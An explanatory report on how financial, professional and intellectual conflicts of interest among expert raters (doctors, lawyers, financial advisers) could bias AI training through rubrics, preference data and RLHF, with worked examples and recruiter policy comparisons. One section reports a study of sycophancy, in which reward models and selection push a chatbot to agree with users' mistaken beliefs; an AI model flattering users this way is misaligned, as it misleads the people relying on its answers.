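# Conflicts of interest among the medical, legal and financial experts who train AI models

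## How experts train models and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and financial professionals to help train and test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These expert raters write example answers, choose between a model's answers, draw up marking criteria and mark answers against them. Their judgments influence the answers a patient gets from a chatbot about a drug, or a tenant gets about a lease.

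Many of the experts who rate AI models' answers have interests outside the rating job. A cardiologist may take speaking fees from a drug company, and a lawyer may represent insurers. Researchers have studied such conflicts of interest in medicine for decades, mostly in research, prescribing and clinical guidelines. No published study yet compares expert raters' outside ties with the ratings they give, so any estimate of the problem has to rely on that medical research.

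### Four routes from expert to model

Suppose a patient asks an AI model, "I am 68 and take warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Should I switch to one of the newer blood thinners?" Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and warfarin is an old, cheap drug that requires regular blood tests. A cardiologist's idea of a good reply can reach the model in four ways.

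The cardiologist can write the reply, and the lab then trains the model to imitate it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians helped the company improve how ChatGPT handles mental health conversations, some of them by writing ideal responses. Even a small number of such answers may affect a model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialist task.

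The lab may instead use a preference comparison, showing the cardiologist two replies to the warfarin question, one in favour of switching and one against, and asking which is better. People can make only so many comparisons, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, on the collected choices to automate the human judgment, as Lodoen and Orchard (2025) explain in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model predicts which answers raters would prefer, and the lab uses its predictions to train the chatbot on far more answers than any rater will read (a later section gives the mathematics).

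The third route is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned lists of this kind into a training signal. In the simpler of their two methods, a grading model checks each criterion separately, and the answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them. An invented rubric for the warfarin question shows what one extra line can do:

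| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the patient has a mechanical heart valve | 10 | met | met |
| Explains that the newer drugs need no routine clotting tests | 5 | met | met |
| Compares what the drugs would cost the patient | 5 | not met | not met |
| Names drug X as the first choice | 5 | not met | met |

Without the last line, both answers earn 15 points out of 20, or 0.75, so training favours neither. With it, answer A falls to 15 out of 25 (0.60) and answer B rises to 20 out of 25 (0.80), so training pushes the model toward naming drug X. In Gunjal's second method, which did better overall, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so the effect of the extra line would be harder to calculate.

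The last step is grading, in which someone reads a finished answer and marks which criteria it meets. Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Increasingly, another model does most of the grading, and the experts' grades are used to check its accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The model they chose agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

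These routes differ considerably in how much of a model's training one expert judgment can affect. A grade applies to one answer. A preference comparison applies to one pair of answers, and although the reward model generalises from it, thousands of other comparisons dilute its influence. A rubric criterion applies at full weight every time a grader uses it. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question during training and scored them all on the same rubric, so each criterion affected 16 rewards every time the question came up.

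Criteria written by experts can also be reused for other products and questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, includes 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), physicians have graded 29,511 answers against those 34 criteria, an average of at least 868 answers per criterion. The same study used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google places in its search results, so physicians who had written criteria for OpenAI were in effect setting the standard for a competitor's product. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses recurring health criteria into general ones for training on questions that no expert has written a rubric for.

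HealthBench and PRBench are tests, but a lab can easily use them as training sets. Gunjal's team trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with the physicians' own rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model had written without them. A lab that lets a model write its rubrics may therefore still be passing on an expert's judgment through the reference answers. If the cardiologist's reply to the warfarin question recommends drug X, a model that builds a rubric from that reply could well make drug X a criterion.

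### What makes an interest a conflict

The experts who write medical guidelines have put the most work into defining a conflict of interest. Akl, Hakoum and colleagues (2022) compared 23 published definitions in *A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest*. They concluded that a person has a conflict when a past, current or expected interest creates "a significant risk of inappropriately influencing" their judgment, decisions or actions in a specific duty. Xun, Estill and colleagues (2024) adopted the same wording for an international reporting checklist in *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines*, although *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* cautions that no single definition is broadly accepted. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.7* sets a very similar test for lawyers, who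 have a conflict when there is a significant risk that duties to someone else, or a personal interest, will materially limit their work for a client.

The medical definition treats a conflict of interest as a risk to a specific duty. Because a conflict is only a risk, a person can have one and still judge well. Akl and colleagues reject the phrase "potential conflict" for the same reason, since every conflict is already a matter of potential. Because the risk is to a specific duty, an interest creates a conflict only when it could distort the task at hand. An expert rater's duty is, roughly, to judge whether an answer serves the person who asked. Speaking fees from the maker of a blood thinner create a conflict when the question is about blood thinners, but not when it is about a sprained ankle. To decide whether an interest is serious enough to count as a conflict, Akl's group suggest looking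 at its relevance to the duty, its nature (cash is worse than educational support), its size and how recent it is. They leave the thresholds to whoever runs the process, which here would be the lab or its recruiter.

Conflicts of interest and bias are distinct, although people often use "conflict" as a polite word for bias. Bias is a systematic tilt in judgments. Training or habit can bias a doctor who has no outside ties, and a doctor with many ties may be unbiased. Errors are random slips that tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate. Corruption is knowingly selling a judgment. Most worries about conflicts concern people who would never do that and who sincerely believe they are being fair.

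Of these, honest disagreement is the hardest to distinguish from a conflict of interest. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental health questions on a shared rubric. Agreement was poor, with a reliability coefficient between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and it was worst on suicide and self-harm. The raters differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that the gaps came from differences in clinical outlook. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Such differences can arise without a financial stake, so a consistent lean in a rater's scores is not enough to show a conflict. A lab that wants to find conflicts needs to know the raters' interests as well as their scores.

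### Five kinds of interest

Akl's group sort interests into seven types, several of which belong to institutions. For individual raters five kinds matter most.

Financial ties, the familiar kind, are fees, salaries, grants, patents or shares from a party that stands to gain or lose from the expert's judgment. The cardiologist who takes speaking fees from the maker of drug X has such a tie. Expected money also counts. Akl and colleagues cite a study of 55 cancer and blood specialists who reviewed medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, and they may have had such jobs in mind while they were still reviewing.

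A rater may also owe loyalty to an employer or a client. A lawyer whose firm defends insurance companies, if asked to grade an answer about contesting a denied claim, would be helping to train a tool that the firm's opponents might use. Raters commonly have such employers. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, published by Becker's, lists doctors from large American hospital groups who worked on HealthBench. Their employment is an ordinary interest, and it would become a conflict only on questions where the hospital has something to gain, such as whether a procedure needs to be done in a hospital.

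Professional interest is the stake that members of a profession share in its income, standing or legal monopoly. In *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) give the example of radiologists on panels that decide whether to recommend breast screening. However, the data the paper cites are too limited to show whether including radiologists changes the advice.

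Experts may also be committed to their own published views. A finance professor who has spent a career arguing for index funds may find it hard to give full marks to a careful answer that favours an actively managed fund. People disagree about whether this should count as a conflict of interest. Akl and colleagues include it but urge caution, noting cases in which the Food and Drug Administration is thought to have kept critics of industry off its panels on the ground that they had "intellectual" conflicts. A lab that disqualified experts for any published opinion would lose its best-informed raters, and quite possibly its most independent ones.

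The rating job creates the fifth kind of conflict. Akl's group describe guideline panellists who vote to please the organisation that convened them, in the hope that it will invite them back. A lawyer who grades contract drafts for a recruiter has the same reason to guess what the client wants, especially if the work pays well and can stop at any time. Screening can strengthen this incentive. Lodoen and Orchard report that, for an early model, OpenAI selected raters who tended to agree with one another. But the lawyer may also fear training a replacement, which is an incentive to mark down any draft good enough to make a lawyer unnecessary. No evidence shows how strong either incentive is.

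A lab's commercial interest in what its chatbot says is a separate problem from the conflicts of interest of the experts who train it. Xun and colleagues similarly distinguish a guideline's funding from the conflicts of the people who write it.

### Three hard cases

The cardiologist who wrote the rubric for the warfarin question would have a conflict of interest if she had also run the trial of drug X with money from its manufacturer. The grant would give her a financial tie and her work on the trial an intellectual one, both highly relevant to the question. The definition requires a significant risk on this duty, which she would meet for any question where drug X or one of its rivals is a plausible answer, even if nobody thinks she is wrong. She would meet it even though her defenders could fairly say that few people know the drug better, and that excluding everyone who has run a trial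 would leave the rating to doctors who have only read about it. If the grant had ended ten years ago, the financial tie would matter less, but she might still be attached to her own results. On questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy, she would be like any other well-qualified rater. A line in the rubric that favors drug X would also influence the model far more than a generous grade for one answer that recommends it.

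A lawyer who trains a model may have to decide whether an answer should say "consult a lawyer". That advice is often right, but it also sends business to the lawyer's own profession. In PRBench, one category of legal criteria credits answers that include disclaimers where necessary and respect "boundaries on unauthorized practice of law", the rules that reserve legal work for lawyers. Nearly half of the legal questions (47%) are from the standpoint of someone without legal expertise, for whom the question of a referral arises.

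By Akl's factors, the lawyer's interest is highly relevant but very small, because no single answer will bring this lawyer a client. For a single rater, it probably falls short of a significant risk. But every lawyer in the pool shares the interest, so their small biases don't cancel out, and a second lawyer who reviews the rubric has the same stake as the first. A definition written for individuals therefore fits this case badly. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2023), in *A New Taxonomy Is Proposed for Defining the Interests of Stakeholders' Representatives*, distinguish the legitimate interests of a group from the conflicting interests of the people who speak for it. Lawyers as a group can legitimately want the public to avoid legal disasters, while the individual lawyer has an interest in fees, and both interests lead to the same sentence at the end of the answer.

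Advice to "see a doctor" is a close parallel in medicine. When *Does the Citation Matter?* rescored Google's summaries without any criteria about seeking care, 247 of them, about 7% of the total, had no accuracy or completeness criteria left, because all the physicians' criteria under those headings had been about referral. This shows how much of a grade can depend on a judgment in which the profession has a stake. It isn't evidence of self-interest, since telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance saves lives. Too much referral also has drawbacks, and Jafari and colleagues warn that people in distress can experience generic disclaimers and refusals as invalidating.

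The last case is a fee-only financial adviser, who is paid by her clients and accepts no commissions from the companies whose products they buy. She grades an answer to the question "My adviser earns a commission on the annuity he recommends. Should I worry?" She has no tie to any annuity company, but she competes with advisers who work on commission, so an answer that makes commissions sound alarming is good for her business. *Management of evidence and conflict of interest in guidelines* lists competition with other professionals among the non-material interests that can sway a judgment. She may, however, have chosen to work for fees because she had already concluded that commissions harm clients, and replacing her with a commission-paid adviser would only introduce the opposite interest. By Akl's factors, she has a moderate conflict on questions that compare ways of paying for advice,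 and none on how bond prices respond to interest rates. A lab would miss this conflict if it asked its raters only about payments from product companies.

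## What labs and recruiters ask experts to disclose

Companies that recruit expert raters seldom publicly ask them to disclose even payments from product companies. Their published rules cover raters' identities, the accuracy of their billed hours and project secrecy. Toloka, a Dutch data company, does require contractors to disclose conflicts of interest, but devotes only one line to the subject.

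### Who recruits the experts, and at what pay

Labs find many of their raters through specialist recruiters. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among those recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In July 2026 Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to the New York Times, cited in Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). That averages about $130 each, or little more than an hour's pay at the rates Mercor offers financial advisers. The company counts more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, so nearly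 all of them have no paid work there on a typical day.

Other recruiters have grown fast. Handshake, which moved into AI training in 2025, had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year. Experts contract with Handshake, not the lab, and Handshake pays them. It advertises rates of $30 to $125 an hour. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

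The $400 in that headline is the top rate for a civil rights lawyer. Lawyers also write marking criteria. ByeByeOffice reposted a Mercor listing for contract specialists who can turn their reasoning into "deterministic rubrics". In finance, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered experienced advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's appetite for risk and plans retirement withdrawals. A listing for junior investment analysts offered about $105 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week.

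Doctors can choose among general recruiters and specialist medical networks. DataAnnotation's *Train AI on Clinical Reasoning* offers them $50 to more than $100 an hour for tasks such as checking a model's claims about drug interactions, dosing and heart rhythms. 24-MAG's *Physician Expert Network* advertises up to $250 an hour. Office Hours' *Expert Data Services* claims a network of more than 50,000 people and sells all the kinds of judgment relevant to this report, from ranking pairs of answers to writing rubrics. Labs can also hire one of its doctors as a part-time chief medical officer, whose views could influence a whole project.

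Most of this work fits around another job. DataAnnotation's contributors typically work 10 to 50 or more hours a week between hospital rotations, clinics or research. Experts who keep their main jobs still have employers, clients and speaking engagements, and recruiters want them partly because they are still in practice. Office Hours advertises that its specialists come from "academic, community, and industry practice settings". A doctor who has worked in industry may know a drug unusually well but may also have been paid by its maker.

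The pay can also strengthen a rater's incentive to please the client. The junior analyst would earn $1,050 to $2,100 a week for 10 to 20 hours of work. But some raters dislike what they are helping to build. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week. She told a Wall Street Journal podcast that "my job is actually making this more of a monster", and she has since moved to a sales job. Her account doesn't show that such feelings affect how raters grade.

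### What recruiters ask

Under its published rules, Mercor tracks contractors' time and takes periodic screenshots of their computers while they work, looking for idle hours, shared accounts, forbidden use of AI and leaks of project material. Since July 2026 it has also blocked anyone who signs in through a VPN, which hides a user's location, with no individual exceptions. Its background checks cover identity, credentials and criminal history. Neither its conduct policy nor its list of public policies mentions financial ties to companies whose products an expert may have to judge.

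The table compares four recruiters' published terms and conduct rules. "No public sign" means that the published rules contain no such request, though the recruiter may still make one in private.

| Recruiter | Credentials | Confidentiality | Outside work | Financial ties | Recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Checks them | Required | Contracts have clauses on competing work and exclusivity | No public sign | No public sign |
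| Toloka | Must be accurate | Required until five years after leaving | Allowed, even for competitors | Requires disclosure of any conflict of interest | Raters may decline any task |
| Outlier, owned by Scale AI | Must be accurate | Required | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign |
| HumanSignal | Must be accurate | Required | Allowed, including for an employer | No public sign in its rules on tasks and conduct | Raters select their tasks |

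Toloka's (2026) terms for freelancers incorporate its *Supplier Code of Conduct*, which requires suppliers to "disclose and address any potential or confirmed conflict of interest". Read broadly, that covers a cardiologist's speaking fees from the maker of drug X. But a separate supplier code on Toloka's main website gives examples of conflicts such as having a close relative on Toloka's staff or being under Toloka's "substantial influence". Purchasing departments usually worry about such ties because they want to know whether a supplier won its contract fairly. A cardiologist who read those examples could honestly conclude that she had nothing to report.

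Toloka's freelancers can also turn down any task, and they can abandon one with explicit content at any time without penalty. The cardiologist could therefore decline questions about drug X. This would be a form of recusal, but it depends on her noticing the conflict, and she isn't paid for tasks she declines. Toloka already requires freelancers to report within five business days if certain facts about their licences or sanctions status change. It could easily add new financial ties to that list.

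Some companies that sell access to experts already have broader conflict clauses. Under OnFrontiers' *Expert Participation Agreement*, experts promise that their work will not create a conflict of interest, or even the likely appearance of one. A recruiter of AI raters could copy this clause, but would learn nothing about the interests that an expert considered and dismissed before signing. A list of the expert's ties would be more useful for rating work, because a tie may matter for only one question in a hundred.

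Recruiters may ask for more disclosure in private. According to HumanSignal's *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*, contractors may have to sign agreements for particular projects before they start. Toloka's freelancers must follow each customer's policies when working on its tasks. Experts who accept an offer from Mercor sign several agreements, including one on confidential information and inventions. A lab that commissioned a large project on blood thinners may well have used documents like these to ask its cardiologists about drug company money, but no public document shows a lab doing so.

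The background information recruiters collect determines which conflicts of interest they could later find. Mercor requires contractors to confirm that their work history is correct and shares their profiles with companies that are considering them, so a client can see that a lawyer works for a firm that defends insurers. DataAnnotation tests doctors' clinical reasoning for about 30 minutes and tells applicants "No CV required". This may open the work to able people with unusual careers, but the company could also assign a doctor questions about drugs without knowing where the doctor works.

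### What labs publish about their experts

Labs usually describe their experts by profession and experience. For GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations released in 2025, OpenAI used professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders from the same occupations compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Hiding the source should make it harder for graders to mark down the model out of fear for their jobs, unless its style gives it away. It doesn't prevent bias from a grader's tie to a product, because the answer still names the product.

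The hospital groups that Becker's listed for HealthBench give readers an idea of who employs some of the doctors, but readers can learn little from an employer's name about a doctor's consulting fees or shares. Medical journals ask authors to declare such interests, but this helps little here because someone who only rates answers is not usually an author.

### Rules that already bind the experts

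Doctors, lawyers and brokers all work under rules about outside interests. Most of those rules protect people other than the chatbot's users, and they often treat the job of rating the chatbot's answers as the outside interest.

Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.7, a lawyer whose firm defends insurance companies must consider whether a job rating chatbot answers could limit her work for her clients. The rule would cover a job that put her at odds with a client, such as building a tool for the other side in a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the tenant or policyholder who reads the chatbot's answer, because that person is not her client. If anything, it strengthens the loyalty to insurers that might tilt her grades.

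Lawyers also have a duty not to reveal information about a client's case without consent. Pasting a client's contract into a training example without that consent would breach this duty. Mercor's standard terms also rule out work that involves an employer's or client's confidential information. But the duty can also prevent a lawyer from giving a lab a full list of clients. The association's Rule 6.4, which applies to lawyers who help to reform the law, offers a solution. A lawyer who knows that a decision they take part in could materially benefit a client must disclose that fact but need not name the client. A lab could ask its legal raters to do the same for each question.

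The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has long required brokers in the United States to give their firm written notice before they take paid work outside it. In 2025 FINRA proposed limiting this duty to work related to investments, which would probably still include grading a model's portfolio advice. Once notified, the firm may restrict or forbid the work, but the rule doesn't require brokers to tell the lab which products earn them a commission. FINRA's public register shows where a broker is employed, so a lab could at least find out which raters work for firms that sell on commission. Many financial advisers, including most who charge only fees, are not brokers, so the rule does not apply to them.

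For doctors, the most useful rule requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to US doctors. The government publishes the reports in the Open Payments database. Anyone who looked up the cardiologist there would find her speaking fees, even if she forgot to mention them. However, the data appear months after the payment and omit doctors who practise abroad, ordinary shareholdings in listed companies, and payments from businesses that make no drugs or devices, such as insurers. Companies also do not have to report payments to medical students or residents, whom DataAnnotation recruits as well as senior doctors.

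Experts' employers often have their own rules. Stanford Medicine Partners' *SMP Conflict of Interest Policy (Clinicians)* defines "industry" to include technology companies and data service providers as well as drug companies, so a clinician's job with an AI recruiter could fall under it. Nathan Walker, of Rutgers University, took his paid work for Handshake to the university's conflict-of-interest office. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Handshake AI Fellowship*, the office evaluated the arrangement, which did not create a conflict with his research, teaching or service. That review protected the university. It would be up to Handshake or its client to ask whether his university work could affect his ratings.

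Confidentiality makes even this kind of review harder. Toloka treats its customers' identities as secret, except when public agencies request them. On a plain reading, a hospital doctor could tell her employer that she rates answers for Toloka, but not which lab the work is for. The hospital then could not check whether it has a contract with that lab or competes with one of its products.

### The missing study

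As of 5 December 2026, no published study had shown whether expert raters' ties affect their ratings. It remains an open question whether doctors paid by a drug company favour its products when they grade a model, whether lawyers favour their clients' interests, and whether financial advisers favour products that earn them commissions.

A researcher would need to know who rated each answer, what the answer was about and which ties the rater had at the time. Labs and recruiters have the first two, but their secrecy rules keep outsiders from collecting them. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to name customers or share project content. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* lets people say they were contractors, but not imply they worked at a client. Even a doctor who published her own ratings alongside her speaking fees would probably breach her contract.

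A recruiter could do the study much more easily. Office Hours verifies its doctors through their National Provider Identifier, a number the US government assigns to clinicians, and Open Payments uses the same number. Office Hours could therefore match its American doctors to their drug and device payments without asking them anything. It could then compare how doctors paid by a company and other doctors rate the same answers naming that company. Lawyers and financial professionals have no comparable public record of who pays them, so a study of them would have to start with a disclosure form.

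## How biased ratings change a model

Until a recruiter runs that study, the mathematics of training is the best guide to how conflicted raters could affect a model. The standard formulas for training on preference comparisons can turn a small bias in the ratings into a much larger one in the model's answers. The size of the increase depends partly on settings the lab chooses.

### From choices to answers

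A reward model gives every answer a number, its reward. To work out rewards from raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse to find the gap that fits the raters' choices. If raters choose A with frequency p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The calculation takes no account of who the raters were or why they made their choices.

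The lab then trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a number called β (beta) multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the exact solution. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers the rescaling cancels out, which leaves:

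new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

A small β lets the model move far from its starting point, so the same gap has a larger effect. (Shapira's paper uses the letter β for the inverse of this quantity.)

An invented example shows how the two formulas work together. A chatbot can recommend either a brand-name drug or its generic equivalent, and starts out equally likely to do either. Raters with no ties to the manufacturer prefer the brand-name answer 45% of the time. Raters paid by the manufacturer, who make 20% of the comparisons, prefer it 80% of the time. The pooled rate is therefore 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80% = 52%. The lab sets β at 0.1.

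| | Unconflicted raters only | Pool with 20% conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the brand-name answer | 45% | 52% |
| Reward gap | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Starting odds multiplied by | 0.13 | 2.2 |
| Brand-name share after training | 12% | 69% |

A shift of 7 percentage points in the ratings has become a shift of 57 points in the answers. Dividing by a β of 0.1 makes the gap ten times as large, and the pooled rate has also crossed 50%, so training now favors the brand-name drug. The chatbot's brand-name share would rise even if the pooled rate stayed below 50%. If conflicted raters made only 5% of the comparisons, most of the pooled comparisons would still favor the generic, but that share would rise from 12% to 21%.

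### When the effect would be small

The example assumes that the reward model fits the pooled choices perfectly and training reaches the exact optimum. Real systems only approximate both. The example also assumes the chatbot has just two answers to choose from.

The choice of β matters most. With β at 0.5, the conflicted raters would move the brand-name share from 40% to 54%. With β at 1, they would move it from 45% to 52%, the same change as in the ratings. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and that the training questions resemble those the model will get in use. Under these assumptions, a model fitted directly to pooled choices affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater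 at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. Conflicted raters would have influence in proportion to the number of choices they make, and any further influence comes from how hard the lab then optimises for reward.

The effect of biased ratings also depends on how often the model gives an answer to begin with. A chatbot that starts out recommending the brand-name drug 1% of the time would end at 0.1% without the conflicted raters and 2.2% with them. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a model gives a certain kind of answer depends on that kind's starting share multiplied by the starting share of all other answers. This product is close to zero when the model is already nearly certain. A few biased ratings would therefore have little effect on what a model says about a well-established fact, such as that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. They would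 have the most effect on close calls, where labs also have the most reason to consult an expert.

The effect of biased ratings also depends on which answers are compared, since only a comparison between a brand-name answer and a generic one can directly create a reward gap between the two kinds. Strong preferences have more effect than mild ones because the gap depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the brand-name answer. A few strong rejections by unconflicted raters can therefore offset a good deal of mild favouritism. Suppose raters choose the brand-name answer 65% of the time in eight pairs and 5% of the time in two others, perhaps because the brand-name answers in those two leave out a serious warning. They choose it 53% of the time overall, yet the average reward is slightly higher for the generic answers.

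Shapira's team tested the mechanism on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they chose from, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and the less often it did so on the rest. This supports the prediction about the direction of the change, but it provides little evidence about whether a jump as large as the one from 12% to 69% is realistic.

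### Random error and shared bias

The effect of a few careless raters largely disappears among thousands of others, but the effect of a few conflicted raters may not. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who sometimes chooses by flipping a coin. Coin flips weaken the majority's preference but cannot reverse it. If they replaced the conflicted 20% of ratings in the brand-name example, the pooled preference would be 46% and the chatbot's final brand-name share would be 17%, compared with 69% with the conflicted raters.

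The difference between random error and shared bias also appears in the formula for the error of an average. Suppose each rater's score differs from the right one partly through that rater's own slips and partly through an error common to everyone in the pool. Let σ be the typical size of one rater's total error, and let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors. The typical error of the average of n raters is then:

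σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the term containing n approaches zero, but ρ remains. The table gives the error of the average when a single rater is typically off by one point.

| Number of raters | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

If the correlation among raters is 0.1, any number of them is worth at most 10 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to raters whose working conditions distress them. They imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200. Members of each group share an employer or a region, which gives them a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters are then worth about 48 independent ones. If they all belonged to a single group, they would be worth about 10. A professional interest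 could have this effect on a pool of lawyers, since they all share it. However, no one has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers, and the paper's figures are only illustrations.

Conflicted raters who lean the same way can bias a model even if their errors are otherwise unrelated and they don't know one another or work for the same recruiter. The pooled rate shifts by the share of conflicted ratings times the size of their bias. In the brand-name example, that is 20% of 35 points, or 7 points. If half of the conflicted raters took money from a rival manufacturer, their biases would partly cancel.

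Collecting more ratings from the same pool can entrench the problem. With 100 comparisons, the pooled 52% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the reward model might well favour the generic by chance. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin falls to about 0.3 points, and the reward model will almost certainly favour the brand-name drug.

A lab also can't assume that ordinary inconsistency among raters is random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of ratings and found that inconsistent raters tended to err in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The make-up of a pool of raters can therefore change its verdicts even when no rater has a conflict of interest.

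### Rare topics

Thousands of doctors could rate an answer about blood thinners, but perhaps only five are available for a question about a rare metabolic disease. Suppose 20% of the whole pool is conflicted on such questions, and the five raters are a random draw who each make the same number of comparisons. Under the assumptions of the brand-name example, the result depends heavily on luck:

| Conflicted raters among the five | Chance | Brand-name share after training |
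|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% |
| One | 41% | 69% |
| Two or more | 26% | 97% or higher |

With 500 raters, the conflicted share would nearly always be between 16% and 24%, and the final brand-name share between about 56% and 80%. The bias would remain, but it would be predictable, and a lab that knew its size could correct for it. With five raters, a lab that knew the average rate of conflicts across its pool would know very little about how biased the ratings for this disease were.

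The raters are also unlikely to be a random sample of experts. When a disease has only one or two treatments, many of the doctors who know them well may have helped to test them, often with the manufacturer's funding. Rubrics make the problem worse, because a single expert may write all the criteria for a rare topic, with no other experts' judgments to average out any bias.

The reward model may reduce the effect, since it also learns from ratings on related questions. If raters consistently prefer cheap generics in answers about similar drugs, some of that preference may carry over to answers about the rare disease. Bias in the ratings of common drugs could spread the same way.

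### Experiments that change only the labels

Training the same model twice, changing only the labels, is the most direct way to see how much ratings matter. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of 11,000 questions that require a model to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as a risk of bleeding. The benchmark's creators had used older AI models and computer scripts to produce the reference answers, and some of those answers were wrong. One script counted the same finding twice when calculating a coma score, and some questions had no valid answer because the notes lacked the necessary information.

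Ye's team had a newer model work out the answers again, with access to web search and a calculator. It ran five times on each question, and the team generally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. Using this method, the team found that about 27% of the original test answers were probably wrong. Doctors then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores, mostly without seeing either the new or the original answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

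The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. One copy was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On 887 test questions, the copy trained on the original answers scored 62.6% and the other scored 71.4%. The copy trained on the new answers scored higher under all nine combinations of training settings the researchers tried.

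Part of the gap comes from how the researchers graded the test. They marked both models against the new answers, which favored the model trained on answers from the same process. On 7.4% of the test questions, the new answer was that the score could not be calculated. The original benchmark had no such answer, so training on it never rewarded abstaining. These questions could account for much of the gap.

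The experiment is evidence only that models are sensitive to their labels. The original answers were wrong because software had misread notes or applied faulty rules, and no one had a stake in them. The errors also varied in direction, which may help explain why a 27% difference in labels led to a gap of only about nine points. Labels that all favoured one company's drug might reduce overall accuracy less but strongly affect the few questions where that drug was an option, and a lab that checked only the overall score could miss this effect.

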